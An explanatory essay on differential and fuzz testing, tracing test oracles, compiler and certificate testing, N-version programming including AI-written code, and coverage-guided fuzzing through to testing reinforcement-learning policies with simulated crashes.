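# Differential and fuzz testing of decision-making models

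## What it means to test a policy

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation of a task that unfolds step by step. Policies steer simulated cars, keep two-legged robots upright and advise pilots how to avoid an approaching aircraft. Many of them are neural networks, so nobody can find their faults by reading the code. Engineers instead use two techniques borrowed from the testing of ordinary programs. Differential testing runs two or more systems on the same input and treats a disagreement as a sign of a fault. Fuzzing generates large numbers of inputs and watches for failures. Both techniques need a way to tell a failed run from a good one, and finding one is a large part of the difficulty of testing a policy.

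### Test cases and oracles

Testing a program means running it on a chosen input, called the test case, and comparing what it does with what it should do. The procedure that decides whether the program passes is called the test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. A sorting program has an easy oracle, which checks that the items are in order and that none is missing. A program that looks for the shortest delivery route through a thousand addresses has no such check, because nobody knows the shortest route. The oracle problem arises when the correct output is unknown or would take too much computation to find. In the worst case, a person has to judge every result.

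Testers rely on partial oracles. Barr and colleagues call a check for outcomes that are wrong in almost any program, such as a crash, an implicit oracle. They also define the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and judge real oracles against it. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Real oracles generally lack at least one of these properties.

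The oracle problem can disappear for small decision problems. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) ranks the available actions in every state using a model checker, a program that computes exact properties of a mathematical model. It then grades a language model's explanations against that ranking. Most tasks for which people train neural networks are far too large for model checking.

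### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a step-by-step task is the Markov decision process (MDP), usually written as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states the task can be in.
- A is the set of actions.
- T gives the transition probabilities: T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function, which returns a number for each action taken in each state.
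- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Some definitions, such as the one in *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026), also include the set of states in which a run may begin. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

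In a toy example, a car drives towards a wall. The state is the pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed, both whole numbers. At each step the car keeps its speed or lowers it by 1 (never below 0), then moves that many units. If d reaches 0 or less, the car has crashed. Distance alone is not enough to define the state, because a car 8 units from the wall can stop in time at speed 2 but not at speed 5. The choice of reward function would not change which runs end in a crash.

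A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The policy under test in this braking example is a rule of thumb that brakes when d is at most 2v and otherwise keeps the speed. Running a policy from a start state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, a₁, r₂ and so on. The cumulative reward is the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T over the T steps of the run. The discounted cumulative reward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, stays finite even for tasks that never end, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

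Discounting matters to a tester because training on discounted reward puts little weight on late crashes. With γ = 0.99, a penalty at step 200 counts for about 14% of its full size when the run begins, although the car's owner would presumably consider a crash at that step as bad as an earlier one.

A test case for a policy is then an initial state. The tester sets the environment to that state, lets the policy act until the run ends, and passes the result to the oracle (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*). The braking example is deterministic, so each initial state gives one trajectory and one verdict. In other tasks, the trajectory can vary because a stochastic environment can move to different next states after the same action, or because a stochastic policy can choose different actions in the same state.

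Randomness in either the policy or the environment makes a test hard to repeat. Mazouni and Gotlieb point out that in the driving simulator CARLA, other vehicles choose a random direction at intersections and the tester cannot fully control the choice, so a start that fails once may pass the next time. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) make tests repeatable in simulators that allow it. Each test case consists of a start and a key that fixes every random draw of the environment, and the policy is made deterministic by always taking its most probable action. He and colleagues assume that policy and environment are both deterministic. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) keep the environment stochastic and fix only the policy, arguing that many safety-critical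 fields do not accept randomized actions. That seems closer to real use, but one failed run then shows only that failure is possible. To learn how likely it is, the tester has to run the same start many times.

### Why a policy is harder to test than an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. A tester with a set of labelled pictures has an oracle for each one, and misclassifying one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, contrast this with reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a policy by reward, in which there are no independent samples or true labels, only actions and the rewards that follow.

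A policy's inputs are not independent, because each action helps determine the next state. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on how much this can hurt a policy that learns by copying an expert. If the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the penalty is at most 1 per step, then its expected total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The first mistake can come at any step, and it may lead to states that were absent from training, where the policy keeps making mistakes until the run ends. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, whereas a classifier with the same error rate makes an average of 0.1 mistakes on 100 independent images.

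That is a ceiling, and Ross and colleagues also show when things go better. If a good driver could get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, and the policy's error rate is low in the states its own actions lead to, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Some trained policies do seem to recover well. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, ran a driving policy in CARLA 1,000 times from random starts, for ten seconds or 100 frames each, and forced the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. With one frame in a hundred overridden, no run ended in a collision. With 10% of the frames overridden, 2.3% of runs did, and with half of them, 11.5%. (Ten seconds is short, and if the forced turns went both ways within a run they would partly have cancelled out, so this is probably a gentle test of recovery.)

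A plainly wrong action often does no harm, and a run can fail even when every action in it looks right. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues) gives an example with two states. In each state, one action leads straight to the goal and another leads to the other state. A policy that always crosses over never reaches the goal. Crossing over is acceptable in either state taken alone, because a policy could cross once and then go to the goal, so an oracle that inspected single actions would pass this policy.

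For these reasons, most oracles for policies evaluate the whole trajectory. Testing a policy therefore takes more computation than testing a classifier, because each verdict requires a complete simulator run rather than a single computation. The tester also has to define failure. Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish functional faults, where the run enters a state that violates a requirement, from reward faults, where the cumulative reward falls below some threshold. A run can have one kind of fault without the other. For example, a car that ignores stop signs may arrive early and collect a high reward.

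A crash is entry into a state that the tester has defined in advance as a failure. Crashes serve as an implicit oracle, as they do in ordinary software, but the tester has to define them anew for each task. In the study by Kang and colleagues, a walking robot fails if it falls within 300 steps. Their CARLA runs fail if the car collides or has not reached its destination after 200 steps, so a crash need not involve a collision. Reward is harder to judge because of the oracle problem. According to He and colleagues, the highest achievable reward in complex environments is usually unknown or cannot be found by analysis, so a tester who sees a robot arm finish its job cannot tell whether it wasted energy on the way.

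### Which crashes are the policy's fault

Even a clear crash does not prove that the policy is at fault, because some starts lead to a crash under every policy. A start is solvable if some policy could avoid the crash from it. Betten and colleagues observe that a test from an unsolvable start gives no information about the policy's quality.

In the braking example, a car that brakes at every step from speed v moves v−1 units, then v−2, and so on down to 0, for a total of v(v−1)/2. No policy can stop the car in a shorter distance, because each step lowers the speed by at most 1. A start is therefore solvable exactly when d exceeds v(v−1)/2. At speed 5, d must be more than 10 units.

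Take two starts at speed 5, one with the wall 8 units away and one with 11.

| After step | d = 8, braking at once | d = 11, policy under test | d = 11, braking at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v = 5, d = 8 | v = 5, d = 11 | v = 5, d = 11 |
| 1 | v = 4, d = 4 | v = 5, d = 6 | v = 4, d = 7 |
| 2 | v = 3, d = 1 | v = 4, d = 2 | v = 3, d = 4 |
| 3 | v = 2, d = −1: crash | v = 3, d = −1: crash | v = 2, d = 2 |
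| 4 | | | v = 1, d = 1 |
| 5 | | | v = 0, d = 1: stopped |

The policy under test crashes from both d = 8 and d = 11, but only the crash from d = 11 is a fault of the policy. From d = 8 it brakes at once, since 8 is less than 2v = 10, and keeps braking until the car hits the wall. No policy could have avoided that crash. From d = 11 it keeps its speed for one step, because 11 is more than 10, and the car can then no longer stop in time. Braking at once would have stopped it one unit short of the wall.

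The rule of thumb fails because it allows a braking distance proportional to speed, while the distance needed to stop grows roughly with the square of the speed. At speed 3, the car needs more than 3 units to stop and the policy starts braking when 6 or fewer remain, so it stops in time from every solvable start. At speed 5, the car needs more than 10 units but the policy brakes only when 10 or fewer remain, so it crashes from every start.

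An oracle that reports every crash as a fault is thus incomplete in Barr and colleagues' sense, because it rejects the run from d = 8 even though no policy could have done better. Steinmetz and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a state as a bug in a policy only if some other policy does better from that state.

This definition identifies bad starting states but not where in the run the policy went wrong. Suppose the wall is now at d = 26. The policy keeps its speed for four steps, through d = 21, 16 and 11 to 6, and then brakes into the wall. The start at 26 is a bug, although keeping speed there was harmless because 21 units are still enough to stop. The crash becomes unavoidable when the policy keeps its speed at d = 11, but a tester who looked only at the last moments before impact would see only hard braking. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov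 and colleagues (2025) reserve the word fault for such an action, one that can take the run from a state where some policy could still guarantee safety to a state where none could.

The braking example comes with a formula for solvable starts, but realistic tasks seldom do. In the CARLA experiments of Kang and colleagues, a start consists of 66 numbers covering the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles, and they judge it impractical to check every generated start for hidden constraints that would make the task impossible. Whoever writes a test can sometimes supply evidence that it is solvable. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which concerns AI agents that carry out instructions, defines a test as an environment, an instruction, a pass-or-fail checker and a reference solution; a reference solution that passes the checker shows that the task can be done. A fuzzer that produces thousands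 of starts has no such solutions and needs another way to check solvability, such as a second policy or a search program. Steinmetz and colleagues show how hard this can be, because deciding whether a state is a bug includes optimal planning as a special case, and a learned policy is most useful where planning is infeasible.

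## Differential testing of programs

Testers used a second program as an oracle for ordinary programs long before anyone used a second policy to test a policy. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* calls a program non-testable if the oracle problem arises for it. Many such programs were written to find an answer nobody had, so there is nothing to check their output against. Weyuker's main remedy was the pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to the same specification. If the specification allows only one answer and the two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one program is wrong. If the outputs agree, both programs may be right, or both may be wrong in the same way.

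### Testing independent versions against each other

Engineers of safety-critical software adopted the idea early, calling it back-to-back testing or comparison testing. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) lists software for nuclear plant protection and the SP-300 automatic landing system among the early cases. The method appealed to engineers because it lowered the cost of testing. Nobody had to work out the expected outputs by hand, so a machine could generate and run tests unattended until two versions produced different outputs.

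The second program can be much simpler than the first, because it does not have to be fast. At the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, Sturgis tested about 700 lines of microcode, the lowest-level instructions of a processor, against a plain simulation of what they should do (*An Effective Test Strategy*, 1985). Both programs ran the same randomly generated sequences of calls. Sturgis fixed 38 bugs this way in four weeks, then installed the microcode in a live system, where five more turned up. The random tests had never triggered two of them. Comparing the programs could not have revealed the other three, because Sturgis had programmed the same misconceptions into both. Two of the misconceptions came from the written description on which Sturgis had based both programs.

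### McKeeman's procedure for C compilers

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) gave the method its present name. McKeeman worked at Digital Equipment Corporation on compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Compilers suit the method well because several companies sell C compilers that should all follow the same standard, so the tester doesn't have to write the independent versions.

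The first step is to generate test programs. A random string of characters is a poor test because the compiler rejects it before running most of its own code. McKeeman's team built test inputs at seven levels of validity. From level 2 upwards, they used a stochastic grammar, which gives each of the language's grammar rules a probability and expands the rules at random.

| Level | Test input | What came of it |
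|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | One compiler crashed on a line too long for its buffer |
| 2 | Valid words and separators | One compiler could not read a hexadecimal number with many leading zeros |
| 3 | Grammatically correct programs | One compiler rejected the legal expression 1==1==1 |
| 4 | Programs that also use types correctly | Some programs compiled and ran, so the team could compare their outputs |
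| 5 | Programs that obey every rule checkable before running | Most programs ran, but many stopped at a division by zero |
| 6 | Programs that also break no rule while running | A difference in output was now likely to be a bug |
| 7 | Programs built around a partly handwritten model | Programs printed their variables, which made differences visible, and could look more like real code |

Level 6 deals with operations that the C standard leaves undefined, such as shifting a number by more places than it has bits. A compiler may handle them in any way, so two correct compilers can disagree. McKeeman saw no way to rule out programs containing these operations in advance without also losing some valid ones, so the team checked for them after two compilers disagreed. The generator produced the same program again with each arithmetic operator replaced by a function that first tested whether the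 operation was legal. If the new version reported a violation, the team discarded the test.

A central program then sent each test to every compiler, compared the results, and sorted them by outcome: the compiler under test crashed, it ran forever, some of the compiled programs stopped abnormally, or they all finished but their outputs differed. When a rival's compiler crashed or hung, the team discarded the test because the aim was not to find bugs in other companies' compilers.

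A failing test of 500 or 600 lines is of little use to the person who has to fix the bug, so McKeeman's team used a program to shrink such tests automatically. The program tried 23 kinds of change, such as removing a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and ran the test again after each change. It kept the change if the failure remained and undid it otherwise, stopping when a full round of changes left the test as it was. This often took 10,000 compilations or more and typically left a few lines that showed the same bug.

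The last step was the hardest because the developers disliked the method, which exposed new bugs every day, most of them in the comparison compilers but a significant number in DIGITAL's own. They already had a backlog of customer complaints, and they argued that nobody would ever write code like the test programs. The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who was visiting the group, expressed one of their objections as, "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." McKeeman partly agreed. The paper recommends differential testing for software with few known bugs left, and only where the developers want better testing. Fixing the bugs also had a practical benefit, because a random tester keeps finding the same bug until someone removes it.

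### Csmith and frankencerts

The best-known success of McKeeman's approach is Csmith, a generator of random C programs that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 their highest priority, which blocks a release until someone fixes the bug. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. For example, one version of GCC miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

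Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code exist to give every test program exactly one meaning. The C standard of the time had 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. To avoid these, Csmith builds each program piece by piece from a grammar, tracks which memory each pointer may refer to, and drops any new piece that fails a safety check. Where it cannot establish safety in advance, it adds a check that runs with the program, for instance around additions that might overflow. Each finished program prints a checksum of its global variables, which the tester compares across compilers or across settings of one compiler. With three or more compilers, the tester suspects a bug in any whose checksum is in the minority.

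CompCert is a compiler whose optimisations have been mathematically proven correct. Csmith found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but after about six years of processor time it had found no wrong translation in the version then under development. Testing had found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler tested, so the proof evidently prevented such errors in CompCert.

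Differential testing also works when a program outputs only yes or no. Web browsers and other programs use SSL/TLS libraries to check certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. Brubaker, Jana and colleagues (2014) tested these libraries in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*. According to the slides for the paper, the libraries' own test suites held between 9 and 54 certificates each, most of them merely well formed. The researchers cut real certificates into parts and recombined the parts at random. When one library accepted a recombined certificate and another rejected it, they looked for the reason.

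They generated 8,127,600 of these "frankencerts" and found 208 discrepancies. The 208 counts disagreements, not bugs, but some of the causes were serious. Two libraries, MatrixSSL and GnuTLS, would accept fake certificates for any website if the owner of an ordinary certificate in an old format had issued them. Random generation was also inefficient, since most of the eight million certificates produced no disagreement.

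### Do independent programs fail independently?

Differential testing relies on different programs making different mistakes. The best-known test of that assumption came from N-version programming, in which several versions of a program run side by side in actual use and the majority decides the output. Its advocates assumed that versions written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each student so that they would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million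 random inputs. They counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. To see how often they should have failed together by chance, let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

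P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

The probability P₁ that exactly one version fails follows from the same rates, and the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates about 127 joint failures for a million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above that figure. Eight versions failed at once on two of the inputs.

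The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is 0. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed the experiment.

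Shared failures hardly matter to a tester who can compare all 27 versions. Knight and Leveson's tables imply that at least one version failed on about 16,500 inputs, that only one version failed on 92% of these, and that no more than eight failed on any one input. Comparing all the versions would therefore have flagged every failure. When a tester has only two versions, it matters a great deal which two they are. Version 25 failed on 97 inputs, and version 3 failed on 94 of the same ones. If their wrong outputs were also identical, a tester who compared those two would have caught version 25 on only three inputs.

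Knight had first concluded that comparison testing would be dangerous for critical software, but softened that view in 1987 after examining the faults more closely. Pairs of faults that behaved identically on every input were very rare. Usually two faults gave the same wrong answer on some inputs and failed separately on others, so more testing would eventually reveal them. Suppose one version has a fault that causes an error on one input in 10,000, and the other version makes the same error on 90% of those inputs. The tester then needs about 100,000 tests on average to see a disagreement instead of 10,000, which is inconvenient but feasible on a computer.

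Recent evidence from programs written by AI is less comforting. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million inputs. The other 21 had 429 joint failures, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these 21 programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, which Knight had found to be very rare. If their wrong outputs also match, comparing the two programs on more inputs won't reveal the faults.

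Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains the points. Changing the programming language or the agent did not remove the problem. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that reduction came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. The worst trio failed on 419 inputs.

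One specification is not enough to support a general conclusion, but a larger study found similar results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, independence predicts F₁F₂/T shared failures, so programs that fail 20 and 10 tests out of 100 should share two. The measured overlap was far larger than independence predicts. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, this share fell below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompt.

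Shared errors seem to be less of a problem for C compilers. Yang and colleagues, who knew of Knight and Leveson's result, never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They explain this by saying that most compiler bugs arise in the stages that work on an internal form of the program, and that this form differs greatly between compilers. They admit that they would have missed an error common to all the compilers. If they are right, a tester should look for a second system that works differently inside, because having a separate author is not enough.

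### False alarms and intended differences

Shared faults hide bugs, but programs can also disagree when there is no bug, for example because of undefined behaviour or rounding. Two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can differ in the last digit. McKeeman's team therefore printed only a few significant digits of such results, and Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers one function for comparing numbers to limited precision. Both methods miss real errors smaller than the tolerance.

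When differential testing compares a program with an earlier version of itself, some of the differences may be intended. Google uses the method this way, according to *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han, 2019), which draws on a survey of 117 of the company's engineers and the logs of 2,104 differential tests. Engineers run the old and new versions of a system on the same data, often a sample from real use, and look at what changed. This comparison can't reveal a bug that both versions contain. It also flags the intended effects of a new feature, and if the feature alters every output, a difference caused by a bug is easy to miss among the rest.

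Two runs of the same version of a large system can also differ, because results can depend on timing, outside services or random choices. One engineer told Gulzar and colleagues that the team had compared a version with itself as a check, and the test had reported a significant regression. In the logs of 282,423 test runs, either 33% or 60% ended with a difference (the two counts are swapped between the paper's text and its table).

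The engineers deal with this mostly by filtering. They write rules for what the comparison program should ignore, set thresholds for how much numbers may differ, and strip styling code from web pages before comparing the content. Someone who knows the system then has to read the remaining differences and decide whether each is good or bad. Slowness was the most common complaint, raised by 66 of the engineers, and around 50 mentioned unreliable results.

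Even so, 58% of them rated the tests at 8 or more out of 10 for usefulness, a much warmer reception than McKeeman had received. This is probably because the engineers already wanted to know whether their changes to a shared system would break another team's features. McKeeman's developers, by contrast, got bug reports they had not asked for, about code that no customer had written.

### Comparing neural networks on the same image

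*DeepXplore* (2017) applied differential testing to neural networks. Image classifiers have a severe oracle problem on pictures that nobody has labelled, but several networks trained for the same task can serve as one another's pseudo-oracles, which is how *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes the approach. Csmith and frankencerts rely on chance to produce a disagreement, whereas *DeepXplore* introduced a search that uses the networks' internals to create one.

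It starts from an image x to which all the networks give the same label c. Suppose there are three networks, and let Fₖ(x) be the confidence of network k that the label is c. The search changes the image so as to increase

F₁(x) + F₂(x) − λ₁F₃(x) + λ₂f(x).

The first two terms keep two networks confident of the original label, and the third pushes the remaining network away from it. In the last term, f(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. Raising this output increases neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input has activated. This is analogous to code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests have run. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims. Because a neural network is a differentiable function, the search can compute which small change to each pixel raises the sum fastest, make that change, and repeat until the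 networks disagree. Limiting the changes, for instance to altering the lighting or covering a small patch, keeps the image plausible.

*DeepXplore* found thousands of wrong results across 15 networks and five datasets. On average, it found one within a second on an ordinary laptop. Its inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial inputs, which are images altered to fool a network.

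Disagreement between networks has proved more useful than neuron coverage for finding defects. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing coverage produced test sets that detected fewer defects and looked less natural. Comparing networks can still miss errors, just as comparing ordinary programs can, because networks trained on the same data may all mislabel the same picture. But when two classifiers give different labels to a picture that has only one correct label, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement between policies is much weaker evidence of an error, because two policies can take different actions in the same state and both reach the goal.

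## From fuzzing programs to fuzzing policies

Fuzzing needs no second program for comparison because it uses an implicit oracle, the assumption that a program should not crash, whatever its purpose. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace the method to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a telephone line. The rain put stray characters on the line, which crashed ordinary programs. The three then wrote a program named fuzz to produce random characters.

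Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990) fed random characters from their program fuzz to 88 Unix utilities, including editors, compilers and the mail program, in streams of up to 100,000 characters. They counted a utility as failing if it crashed or hung, and did not check whether its output was correct. On the six versions of Unix that they tested in full, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed. The lowest failure rate was for a commercial release that had been through product testing.

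Most of the causes were ordinary, such as writing past the end of an array. A more unusual crash came from the text !o%8f, which a tester would be unlikely to think of. It crashed a popular command shell because the shell copied the text into an error message and passed the message to a function that read %8f as an instruction to print a number.

Miller and colleagues could not estimate how many bugs remained. In the 1995 follow-up *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues found that the systems were noticeably more reliable but still had significant failure rates. *Fuzz MacOS*, a later study of Apple's system, crashed only 7% of the command-line utilities, but 22 of 30 graphical programs crashed or hung.

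### The coverage-guided loop

Random characters rarely get far into a program that expects structured input, as McKeeman also found with C compilers. Google's *american fuzzy lop* (AFL), originally the work of Michal Zalewski, gets further by building on its own partial successes. It keeps a corpus of inputs, each of which is a seed, and repeats a short loop:

1. Pick a seed from the corpus.
2. Mutate it, for instance by flipping bits or deleting a block.
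3. Run the program on the mutated input.
4. If the program crashes or hangs, save the input for the tester.
5. If the run did something new inside the program, add the input to the corpus.

"Something new" usually means an edge, a jump from one block of code to another, that no earlier run had taken. According to the *Technical Details* of AFL++, AFL's successor, large changes in how often a run takes an edge also count. Running a loop twice instead of once counts as new, but running it 48 times instead of 47 does not.

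The same document reports a test on GNU patch, a program that applies a file of edits to a text. The only seed was a dummy text file, which reached 163 edges. Blind fuzzing of comparable length reached 265 edges, and AFL reached 2,597. By then AFL had assembled an edit file with four separate parts, because each small step towards the right format reached new code and so stayed in the corpus. The test covered only one program. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues also point out in *Registered Report* that many of AFL's design choices had never been tested.

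Fuzzing also works well with differential testing. Google suggests making a program crash when two arithmetic libraries give different outputs for the same fuzzed input.

A fuzzer also has to set each seed's energy, which *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) defines as the number of inputs the fuzzer generates from a seed when it picks that seed. The paper's example is a program that crashes only on the word "bad!". If each mutation replaces one of the four characters with one of 256 possible characters, the chance of getting the first character right is 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024, and the same holds for each later character. Each correct character reaches new code, so the fuzzer can find them one at a time and needs about 4 × 1,024 ≈ 4,000 inputs. Guessing whole words would take about four billion. A fuzzer that generates a fixed 65,536 inputs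 from each seed before moving on needs about 262,000, most of them wasted.

AFLFast, their modified version of AFL, avoids much of this waste by starting each seed with low energy and raising it at every pick. Its main formula for the energy of seed i is

p(i) = min( (α(i)/β) · 2^s(i) / f(i), M ).

Here s(i) is the number of times the fuzzer has picked the seed, f(i) is the number of generated inputs that followed the same path through the program, α(i) is AFL's rating of the seed, β is a constant above 1, and M is a cap. Dividing by f(i) matters because mutated inputs are concentrated on a few paths. After AFL had run for ten minutes on one tool, 30% of the known paths had a single input each, and 10% had between 1,000 and 100,000.

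In 24-hour runs on GNU binutils, a set of programming tools, AFLFast exposed six vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL and found three more that AFL missed. According to the AFL++ documentation, however, the most effective schedule is a simpler one that gives every seed a low, constant energy.

### What carries over to a policy

Most parts of the loop have an obvious equivalent when the thing under test is a policy.

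| Part of the loop | Fuzzing a program | Fuzzing a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A file or stream of characters | A start |
| Run | One execution | One episode, from the start until the run ends |
| Failure | A fatal error or a hang | A crash, such as a collision |
| Energy | Number of inputs per pick | Weight that decides how often the fuzzer picks a start |
| Sign of new behaviour | New code | No direct counterpart |

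Code coverage fails because a neural network performs nearly the same calculations on every input, so a single run covers almost all of its code. Neuron coverage doesn't work well either. Pang and colleagues object that it rates one input at a time, whereas a policy responds to a sequence of states of any length, and that it requires access to the network's internals. Their fuzzer instead keeps a mutated starting state if it lowers the cumulative reward or leads to a sequence of states unlike earlier ones. They also couldn't use the gradient search of *DeepXplore*, because a tester usually cannot differentiate through a simulator to compute which change to the starting state would bring a collision closer.

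Policy fuzzing is also much slower. Böhme and colleagues report that AFL often generates 80,000 inputs from one seed in about a minute. Pang and colleagues tested roughly 3,500 mutated starting states in 12 hours with a driving policy in CARLA, although a simple aircraft simulation allowed about 160,000. At CARLA's speed, a fuzzer cannot rely on the number of tests alone to find rare failures.

A policy's tester also controls less of the input, normally choosing only the starting state, whereas Miller and colleagues chose every character that a utility read. The tester could intervene during the run by changing the surroundings, the policy's view of them, or its actions. Pang and colleagues argued that testers should not intervene and should judge the run by whether it ends in a crash.

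### Crashes instead of inconsistent actions

Many tests of neural networks look for inconsistency, for example by adding rain to a picture of a road and checking whether the steering angle changes. Pang and colleagues consider this too strict for policies. In one run they changed a single steering command from almost straight (0.02) to a clear right turn (0.5), and the car returned to normal within a few frames. Their larger experiment, which forced the steering in random frames, gave these collision rates in full:

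| Frames with forced steering | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a collision | 0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11.5% |

These figures support the narrow point that an odd action is poor evidence of a fault. They give much weaker support to Pang and colleagues' broader claim that real-world policies can quickly recover from inconsistent decisions. A thousand ten-second runs add up to less than three hours of driving. Even if none ends in a collision, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% per run, or roughly one collision per hour, with the steering wrong for only a tenth of a second in each run. The experiment also tested only one policy, the winner of a track in a CARLA competition, in one simulator.

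Using random frames probably also makes the test more lenient, because real faults tend to persist. Successive frames look alike, so a policy that steers wrongly in one will often steer wrongly in the next.

The timing of a wrong action can matter more than the number of wrong actions. In the braking example, a policy that brakes only when it must, starting from d = 26 at speed 5, keeps its speed for three steps, then brakes for five and stops one unit from the wall. Reversing any one of the first three actions makes the car brake early, which is harmless, but reversing any one of the last five causes a crash.

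Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the same pattern in video games. They altered a policy's input images so that it would choose its least preferred action. In the table-tennis game Pong, this had no effect when the ball was far away, but made the policy miss when the ball was approaching. To find the moments when an attack would matter, they computed the gap between the probabilities of the policy's most and least preferred actions, and attacked only when the gap was large. Across five games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them. Choosing frames this way in a forced-steering experiment might well have produced more collisions.

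Checking for crashes is still the better of the two oracles because it flags only harm that actually occurs, but it misses lesser faults. In their CARLA tests, Pang and colleagues checked only for collisions with vehicles or buildings, so a car that ran a red light and hit nothing would pass, even though the reward function penalises running red lights.

### Changing only the start

Pang and colleagues mutate only the initial state of a run, because successive states must be consistent with each other. If a tester moves a parked van into the road between two frames, the policy may crash, but no real driver faces a van that appears from nowhere.

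This objection is less general than it looks. In an MDP the future depends only on the current state, so continuing from an edited state is the same as starting a new run there. An edit at step 50 is therefore as valid as one at step 0, provided the edited state could occur at all. The objection is stronger when the policy also uses earlier frames, as many game-playing policies do, because the edited frame then contradicts the frames just before it.

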